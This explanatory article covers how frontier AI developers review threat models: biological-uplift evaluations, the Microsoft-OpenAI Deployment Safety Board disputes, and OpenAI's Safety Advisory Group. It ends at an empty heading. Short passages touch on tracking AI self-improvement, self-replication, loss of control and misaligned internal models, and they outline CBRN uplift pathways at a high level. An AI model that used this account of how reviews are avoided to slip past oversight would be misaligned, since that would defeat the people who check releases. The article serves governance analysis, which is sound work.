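# How frontier AI developers review and approve their own threat models

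## What it means to review a threat model inside an AI developer

In AI safety, a threat model describes who or what could cause severe harm with an AI system, by what steps, and under what conditions. Companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, write threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to look for before they release a new model. They describe this procedure in a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for assessing and managing severe risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

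In an internal review, a developer's own employees scrutinize a threat model or the risk assessment built on it. Nearly everything the public sees comes after this review. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. But evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. It is much harder to find out whether anyone inside the company challenged the choice of what to test, and what came of the challenge.

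### From a threat model to a test

The usual example is a novice with some scientific schooling, no specialist training and hostile intent, who wants a biological weapon. The risk pathway, one specific route to harm within a threat model, runs from the idea to the release of a biological agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides it into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

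At each stage, the author of the threat model has to judge what stops the novice today and whether an AI system could remove that obstacle. Some obstacles are gaps in information, and others are gaps in skill, such as not knowing why a procedure failed or what to try next. Specialists call help with these obstacles "uplift". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes AI's role in this pathway as mainly uplift, which makes existing steps easier or more accessible, since nobody has credibly shown an AI model proposing a previously unknown route.

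The developer uses that judgment to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards or further analysis are needed. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold in biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a close equivalent for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

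The threshold then determines the evaluation, which tests whether novices do better with the model than without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran such a test for Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For the biological part, they recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. Some wrote attack plans with the model, some with only a search engine, and some without the model on one day and with it on the next. The study used 527 of these "red teams" across the four domains, and 67 subject experts graded the plans without knowing who had used what. It confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons and found biology the least concerning domain.

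### How an early mistake survives every later test

Now suppose the premise is wrong, and the person to worry about is a trained biologist. In this invented example, a model leaves a novice's near-zero chance of success unchanged but raises a biologist's from 10% to 20%. The developer runs its novice trial without error and finds no effect, the staff interpret the result correctly, and the company releases the model. The danger from biologists has doubled, and no larger sample or better statistics would have revealed it, because the trial included no biologists.

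Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving skilled people out. First, they already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would confuse existing expertise with the model's contribution. Second, most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The second reason is a fair reading of the frameworks, but the first is weaker, since a control group of experts would separate skill from uplift just as a control group of novices does.

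Some evidence suggests that experts could benefit too. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and argue that even modest gains could matter more in absolute terms for groups that already have staff and equipment. They cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. They point out that a good score on written questions is far from a working weapon, but still advise reporting uplift separately for each group of users and never extrapolating from one to another.

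OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this with separate thresholds for skilled actors who use a model to develop a novel agent. OpenAI's threshold covers experts, and Anthropic's covers well-resourced teams. Neither covers an expert who wants help with a known agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three risk tiers. That may be the right tier, since experts could make known agents before AI. But no trial with novices can test this assumption, so if anyone checks it before release, it will have to be a person reviewing the threat model.

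### Where review can happen

A developer makes five separate decisions on the way from a worry to a released model, and someone could review each of them.

| Stage | What the developer decides | A possible mistake in the biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harms | Which severe harms to study at all | Studying deliberate attacks and ignoring accidents by careless users |
| Specifying pathways | Who acts, by which steps, and where AI would help | Assuming that only novices need help |
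| Setting thresholds and tests | How much help is too much, and how to measure it | Choosing a scoring rule that hides a worrying estimate |
| Reading results | Whether the model has crossed the threshold | Treating a small trial with no clear effect as proof of safety |
| Deciding on release | Whether to deploy, and with which safeguards | Relying on a safeguard that nobody has tried to break |

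The pathway a developer chooses to test can determine whether its models appear dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI help often reached expert level or better on computer-based tasks, and Chan and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. A developer convinced that laboratory skill is the main obstacle would run the laboratory trial and be reassured, while one worried about design and analysis would test computer-based tasks and be alarmed.

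Scoring rules deserve the same suspicion. As one of several criteria, Gupta and colleagues compared graders' estimates of the chance of mass casualties with a threshold based on past plots, which was 4% for biology. Graders with technical expertise gave an average of 2.6%, and those with operational expertise gave 19.6%. The rule used the lower figure, so biology fell below the threshold, but the average of the two would have been well above it. On the separate estimate of whether a weapon would be delivered at all, both panels were below the threshold. There is a decent argument for using the lower figure, because an attack has to work both scientifically and operationally, but reviewers should debate that choice before they see the results.

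Most published rules concern the last two stages, reading results and deciding on release. Stelling and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Ten scored at least 50% for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions. Scores for risk modelling, which means working out how a capability turns into a harm, ranged from 4% to 41%. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of harm it had not already listed, and seven scored 10% or less for "challenge functions", people whose job is to push back on management. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the policies by the evaluation group METR, shows much the same emphasis. It opens with thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting, all of which presuppose a finished threat model.

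OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions. Under OpenAI's rules, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "reviews and approves these threat models". Anthropic covers the early stages through its periodic Risk Reports, which must explain how it chose its threat models. Staff comment on the draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. Stelling and colleagues scored an older version of Anthropic's policy, so their figures do not reflect this process.

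### Who reviews, and what they can do

Four kinds of reviewer appear in practice or in proposals. A domain expert, such as a microbiologist, knows the subject and can spot a step that would never work, but may share the field's assumptions. A red cell is an internal team assigned to attack the organisation's own reasoning. (Red-teaming is different, and means attacking the model or its safeguards.) Because everyone expects a red cell to disagree, its members risk less socially by doing so, but they may know less biology than the people they are criticising. A committee includes several departments and tends to leave a record, but it may weaken a sharp objection to reach a compromise. An accountable officer is a named person who has to sign, which makes responsibility clear, but the officer often works from a summary somebody else wrote.

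Reviewers of the same kind can have very different powers. The weakest is the power to comment, since the authors may ignore the comments. A reviewer who can recommend has a right to reach the decision-maker, who can still overrule them. If a reviewer must approve a decision, or sign off on it, the decision should not go ahead without their agreement. A reviewer who can block can stop or reverse a decision that others have already made. Companies use these words loosely, so it helps to ask what happens when the chief executive disagrees with the reviewer. If the release can proceed anyway, the reviewer can only recommend, even if the company uses a stronger word.

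### Why independence matters

How much a review catches depends heavily on whether reviewers think differently from a threat model's authors. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 real pathways to harm and the authors miss 30. The share that nobody catches is 30% multiplied by the fraction of those 30 that the reviewer also overlooks.

- A reviewer who misses things at the same 30% rate, but independently of the authors, leaves 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% undetected.
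- A reviewer who overlooks 80% of what the authors overlooked leaves 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%.

The like-minded reviewer need not be any worse at the job. He or she might also miss 30 of the 100 pathways, but 24 of those are ones the authors missed too. Adding more such reviewers helps slowly. If each new one misses 80% of whatever remains, it takes six to get below the 9% that one independent reviewer achieves. It is therefore worth giving up some expertise for independence. An outsider who misses 60% of all pathways, but does not share the authors' blind spots, leaves only 18% undetected, compared with 24% for the like-minded reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same logic for safeguards, where several imperfect layers protect well as long as they do not all fail together.

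A reviewer's independence and power have to be assessed together, because a company may not act on the pathways a reviewer finds. The independent reviewer catches 21 of the 30 missed pathways. If the company acts on seven of those and dismisses the rest, 23 remain open, about as many as the like-minded reviewer would have left.

Blind spots overlap when people have the same training, read the same internal documents and answer to the same manager. Other industries deal with the last of these through internal audit. In the scheme that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapts for AI companies, an internal audit team assesses the work of the people who take and manage risks, and reports shortcomings to the governing body. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit. Internal audit can also fail because senior management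 can capture the auditors, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns. A separate reporting line makes it safer for auditors to speak up, but it doesn't help them notice a pathway that nobody at the company has thought of.

Employees also have a stake in the company's success, which internal review cannot remove. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. No salaried reviewer could meet that standard, so internal reviewers can be only partly independent.

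### Five questions and three grades of evidence

Five questions can be asked about how any developer reviews its threat models: who reviews them, at what stage, how independent the reviewers are, what power they have, and what is written down and for whom. The importance of the written record is easy to underrate. Recorded dissent is written disagreement that is kept and reaches the people who make or oversee the decision. Without it, when a release goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the reviewers missed the danger or saw it and were overruled. A company would need to fix those two failures differently.

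The evidence behind the answers varies widely in strength. A published rule is evidence of what a company has promised. A company's own report that it followed the rule in a particular case is stronger evidence, though the company chooses what to include. A check by an outsider with access to the relevant records is the strongest. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer may do more internally than it publishes, or less. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card) after committing to share evaluation results.

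Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent and no standard audit exists. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for commissioning such assessments. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the outside work that companies already pay for is mostly about models, such as tests of their ability to deceive or carry out cyberattacks. Even a compliance review may not assess the content of a threat model. Anthropic plans a review roughly every year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a threat model without having to assess whether it identified the right danger.

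## The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, 2022–2023

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The board is the subject of the earliest well-documented dispute at a frontier developer over whether the right people approved a release. According to later accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the board had approved more than it had. He is also said to have wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted another model from review.

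These were among the complaints that built up before OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. The public evidence comes mostly from a 2025 article by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, which several publications have summarised, and from the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI*. In that case, which went to trial in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than press accounts, but it is much stronger on the last episode than on the other two.

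### What the board had to approve

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) gives the fullest official description of the board. The two companies established its processes in 2021, expecting to need a thorough pre-release review well before any regulator required one. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". By October 2023 they had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

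Neither company appears to have published a list of members, so outsiders can't tell how many seats each company held or whether the reviewers also worked on the products. The board's exact power is uncertain too. Microsoft writes of "review", while Hagey's account treats the board as a body whose approval a release needed. (OpenAI also had an ordinary board of directors. To keep the two apart, "safety board" here means the joint body and "directors" means the people who could fire Altman.)

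A model needed review once it reached a capability threshold, but Microsoft also lists "model capability discovery" as part of the review. This was a weakness in the trigger, because somebody had to judge how capable a model was before the reviewers had examined it. That is easy enough for a new flagship model such as GPT-4, but harder for a trial in a single country, an added feature or a cheaper variant. The three disputes were about releases of roughly that kind.

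### The test in India

Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises Hagey, reports that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the safety board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

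The summaries differ on how responsible Altman was. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey, says that Microsoft ran the test and Altman failed to tell the directors. If thezvi is right, OpenAI's chief executive waived a review his company had promised. If the other account is right, Microsoft bypassed a process it had helped design, and Altman's fault was keeping quiet about it. All three summaries retell the same article, so even the points they agree on rest on one reporter's work.

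The trial added little evidence about the episode. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised it with David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness on nonprofits. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Schizer replied that it is "a big problem" if a chief executive withholds that sort of information. Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of the test and was giving his opinion on facts Molo had supplied.

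People who use a model in a public test face the same risks as people who use it after launch. If a company can avoid review by calling something a test, the review protects only the later users. thezvi also argues that the test mattered no less than a release because the model ran as "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and its conversations later entered the training data of other models, with plausibly permanent effects. The claim about permanent effects is speculative.

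### The three enhancements

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

The safety board seems to have been doing its job in this case, and the failure was in what the directors were told about it. The summaries don't identify the enhancements, explain why they were controversial, or establish whether OpenAI released the other two anyway. Altman may have misrepresented a refusal, or he may have described two reviews as finished when they were still under way. The second would be less serious, but it would still have misinformed the directors.

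Toner's video testimony at the trial makes the story more believable but does not confirm it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quotes her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things." Her example was the launch of ChatGPT, which the board learned about on social media. She had already described this on a podcast in 2024, according to Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Directors who were not told about the launch are unlikely to have had a reliable list of safety approvals.

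### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The third episode has the best evidence, because Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, described it under oath. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman's statement was true, and she answered "No."

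Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. Peters identifies the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models, but the summaries of Hagey call it GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. They also report that OpenAI's head lawyer denied giving the advice.

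Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman indicates that the legal team considered a review unnecessary. If the screenshot is genuine, it shows that Altman made the claim. Showing that the claim was false depends on Kwon's account, and even if it was false, Altman could have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer rather than lied. Murati did not see it as an isolated incident. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

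There is reason for some caution about Murati's account because she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she told the court that her criticism was "completely management related". She also criticised the directors for firing Altman and had publicly supported his return, so it is hard to believe she simply wanted him gone.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. Her testimony is weaker support than it looks, because she may well have been repeating what she had learned from Murati. The Verge (2026) describes reports that Murati had given the people who removed Altman a large amount of material, including screenshots and records of text messages. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley also said the false claim came before the model's "launch in India". No other account places GPT-4 Turbo in India, so either McCauley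 or the reporter has probably conflated two episodes.

Accounts also conflict on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo at all. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reports that Molo contended Altman released the model without a safety review. Murati testified under oath that she sent it through the board. Her account is the better one to accept, because she was describing her own actions, while Molo was stating a premise for an expert to comment on. If she is right, the board saw GPT-4 Turbo only because she doubted what Altman had told her and asked the lawyer.

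### The replies, and the verdict

Under cross-examination, Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His lawyers filed a brief objecting to Molo's questioning, Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports. When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them". None of these replies addresses what Kwon told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

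OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is a fair point about Musk's motives, but Murati and Toner had no stake in xAI's success. Microsoft, a co-defendant, tried to distance itself from the events, and its lawyers kept asking witnesses some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. The question is reasonable when applied to OpenAI's internal quarrels, but it wouldn't help Microsoft with the India test, which Microsoft is said to have run.

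The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its conversion into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misreported the lawyers' advice or the safety board's approvals.

### Who decides what a reviewer gets to review

A safety board with a veto can block only the releases that reach it. Suppose a board would stop 90% of the dangerous releases it sees, but one dangerous release in five never reaches it. It then stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. Perfect judgment would raise that to 80%, while reviewing every release would raise it to 90% even if the board's judgment didn't improve. The real gap is probably wider, because people in a hurry have the most reason to avoid a review, and their releases may be the ones that need it most.

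Ruling a release out of scope is an effective way to avoid review because nobody has to overrule anyone. The reviewers haven't seen the model, so they raise no objection, and the company can truthfully say that they never refused it. Such a ruling can also be reasonable. If a company has already reviewed GPT-4, a second full review for each variant could waste a lot of time. thezvi, who is scathing about Altman, concedes that leaving GPT-4 Turbo out "was not crazy" and objects instead to the alleged lie about the lawyers.

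Lawyers are an odd choice to make this ruling, however. They can interpret a rule that requires review for models above a threshold, but whether a particular model is above it is a technical question, which the safety board was better placed to answer. The board could receive a short notice of every planned release or outside test and choose which ones to examine. It would sometimes ask for reviews that turned out to be unnecessary, but that seems a minor drawback compared with leaving the decision to people who want to ship the product.

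The directors also had no good way of noticing when someone had avoided a review. They learned of the India test from an employee, and of the missing approvals because Toner found out. Such sources of information are easy to cut off. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, when Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the directors.

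The directors also felt they couldn't reveal how much of their information came from Murati, and thezvi thinks this was a large part of why they said so little after firing Altman. They didn't explain the firing even to Murati, whom they had asked to take over as interim chief executive, and she and most of the staff ended up backing Altman's return.

If the directors had kept their own list of the safety board's decisions, they could have counted the approvals and seen that the claim about the three enhancements was false. But that list would not have revealed the India test, which the safety board never approved. To catch that, the directors would also have needed a list of every model that either company had given to outside users, compiled by someone independent of both the safety board and the chief executive. They could then have asked for an explanation of any model on the second list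 that had no matching decision on the first.

These accounts cover the approval of releases and contain very little about how anyone at either company argued over threat models. They don't record which harms the safety board considered, what it disliked about the two enhancements it hadn't approved, or whether any member dissented. The nearest thing to evidence about the quality of its reviews is Toner's deposition, in which, according to Lopatto, she compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. That suggests some improvement from a low starting point, but it is one director's impression.

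It is unclear what became of the safety board, and neither company appears to have announced its closure. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited a May 2024 statement by OpenAI that its own Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on models' capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment. Microsoft now has a separate framework.

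## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: what it may decide and who can overrule it

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, a month after the company's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman and he returned. The group, made up of staff from across the company, reviews assessments of catastrophic risk. Formally, it approves OpenAI's threat models, but it can only advise on releases. The chief executive makes release decisions, and the board of directors can reverse them.

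### The 2023 design

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team did the preliminary work. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, initially led the team, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. The team rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

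The team was to send a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. The report would have given the directors an account of the reviews from someone other than Altman, which they lacked in 2022. But this protection was weak, because leadership could change how often the reports came.

Anyone who wanted to change the framework, for instance by adding a risk category, had to write the new wording and summarise the evidence for and against it. The SAG judged the proposal, and its chair passed it to leadership with a copy to the board.

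OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and dropped or loosened several of these arrangements.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change to the framework | The Preparedness team or any other team | Not specified |
| What a proposal must contain | New wording, with evidence for and against | Not specified |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports if its committee requires them |
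| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks on evaluations | Independent audits, as often as the SAG specifies or on request | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |

Under most of these changes, the board learns less unless it asks, and it can't ask about disputes it doesn't know exist. The new version was better in other ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique by ailabwatch, called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

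### From a threat to a recommendation

The 2025 process starts with a choice of what to watch. OpenAI puts the most dangerous capabilities into "Tracked Categories", which it measures for every release the framework covers. There are three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
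2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or by that actor, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

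OpenAI then writes a threat model for the category and derives capability thresholds from it. The SAG has to approve the threat model, but OpenAI doesn't specify which staff write it or what happens if the SAG refuses. Since leadership makes "all final decisions", the SAG's approval may amount to a strong recommendation.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed, including some agents that only its own staff use. In ambiguous cases, the SAG makes the final decision on whether a release needs review. This is better than leaving the question to lawyers, as Altman allegedly said OpenAI had done with GPT-4 Turbo, but a product team that thinks its case is clear may never ask the SAG.

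For each covered release, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also examines a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, matches each to safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI tells it to "strive" for recommendations that disrupt as little as possible while still reducing the risk.

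The Safeguards Report gives reviewers a second chance to consider pathways to harm, but usually only after a model has crossed a threshold. The hypothetical model that helps only trained biologists would never reach the "High" threshold, so nobody would have to write the report that might have alerted a reviewer to that pathway.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "medium" if it helped existing experts create a known CBRN threat. It explained that the rating was no higher because experts already have the expertise and a reputation to lose. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in 2025, saying they played no operational part in its work. A medium rating indeed never stopped a release, but it would have left a written record of the help experts were getting, along with an argument that a reviewer could dispute.

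### How a threat can drop out before anyone tests for it

A threat has to meet all five criteria, so it can look fairly convincing on each one and still probably fail. If the staff are 80% confident that a threat meets each criterion, and the five judgments are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The judgments are surely not independent in practice, so the true figure would be higher.

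The second criterion is the oddest because it means OpenAI doesn't track a danger if nobody knows how to measure it, even though reviewers should worry about dangers that lack a good test. OpenAI addresses this with a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these, and the SAG considers whether the results justify changing the framework. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list, along with a model's ability to survive and replicate by itself.

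OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. In 2023 it had rated persuasion "high" if a model could match a "country-wide change agent" and dramatically affect elections, and "critical" if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It had also illustrated its review process with a hypothetical model that reached "high" in persuasion. Fortune reported the removal in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

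OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would keep studying persuasion, prohibit the use of its products to manipulate political views, and investigate influence operations. An AI-run campaign that swung a national election might fall outside the definition, since it might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. The fifth criterion would also be hard to meet, because opinions usually change gradually and opponents can respond. But OpenAI introduced these criteria in the same document that excluded persuasion, so failing to meet them doesn't show that the exclusion was justified.

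thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive", and replied that a need for action by society did not let OpenAI off the hook. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess it. The model's answer was that the reasoning was coherent but strategically unconvincing, and that persuasion should return at least as a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion isn't worth much as evidence, but the suggestion is a good one. The Research Categories exist for capabilities that fail the criteria and may still be dangerous, and OpenAI did not explain why persuasion was less suitable than the others.

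The 2023 rules, which were in force while OpenAI prepared this change, required a summary of the evidence against any proposed change. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one for the persuasion change. If one exists, it would show whether anyone inside the company made thezvi's argument first.

OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework also sets a far lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

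The return of harmful manipulation is only partial, because it has none of the three risk tiers that OpenAI defines for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluations beforehand. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a laboratory test would miss. But monitoring can only find campaigns that are already under way. Without a tier for manipulation, a model could be much more persuasive than its predecessor and still not cross any threshold that the SAG could apply before release.

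### Who can overrule the SAG

Under Appendix B of the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the SAG's recommendations. "Leadership" means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether a release goes ahead and how much risk to accept. It also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership appoints the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

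OpenAI's leadership can also act without the SAG, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The same clause appeared in 2023, so Altman's dispute with the directors did not lead OpenAI to require SAG review before every release. If a chief executive skipped the SAG, the other rules would still require evaluations and adequate safeguards, but no member of the group could insist on seeing them before a release.

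The board is above leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee dates from May 2024. OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that the committee oversees major model releases. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while "the Board" can reverse a decision or order a different course, presumably including a delay. Appendix B doesn't require a release to wait for the committee, so a reversal could come after the public has the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but users would keep any information they had obtained from it.

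The committee's value therefore depends on how early it hears of a disagreement, and neither version of the framework guarantees that it will hear of one. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the group's "decision and reasoning", but it doesn't require anyone to record a minority view. Because the chair makes the final decision, a divided group could send up the same recommendation as a unanimous one. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, but the summary needn't mention any dissent.

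A member whose objection is rejected could still use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI commits to track and appropriately investigate reports of noncompliance, and to take corrective action if it substantiates them. The policy is much better suited to reporting that a team skipped an evaluation than to objecting that a threat model names the wrong attacker, because approving a mistaken threat model breaks no rule. The framework also doesn't guarantee that a report will reach the board.

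### What changed in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework did not give the SAG new powers. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployments.

The documentation requirements have improved. OpenAI must now document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and include foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this document. A candid document could expose a weak premise, such as the assumption that only novices need help with a known agent.

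The 2026 document also lists who may propose updates to it: the SAG, executive leadership, the general counsel, and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for European purposes. In 2023 any team could make the case for a change, so the formal route is now narrower.

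The Preparedness Framework is overdue for revision by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 the company expected to update it before any model reached a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and promised to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, using essentially the same threshold as in 2025. OpenAI appears not to have released a new version of the framework in between.

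OpenAI's training guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose that staff must write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review that follows. A second person writes a "dissent report" that identifies flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee and auditors also get access.

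The dissent report is much closer to recorded dissent than anything in the Preparedness Framework. It is written even when everyone agrees, so writing it doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker. But the guidelines cover training runs, and they don't give the SAG a veto over a release or require a dissent report on a threat model. OpenAI calls them initial guidelines and is still working on a framework to codify them. According to 卜, the company is still putting them into practice.

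### The people who prepare the evidence

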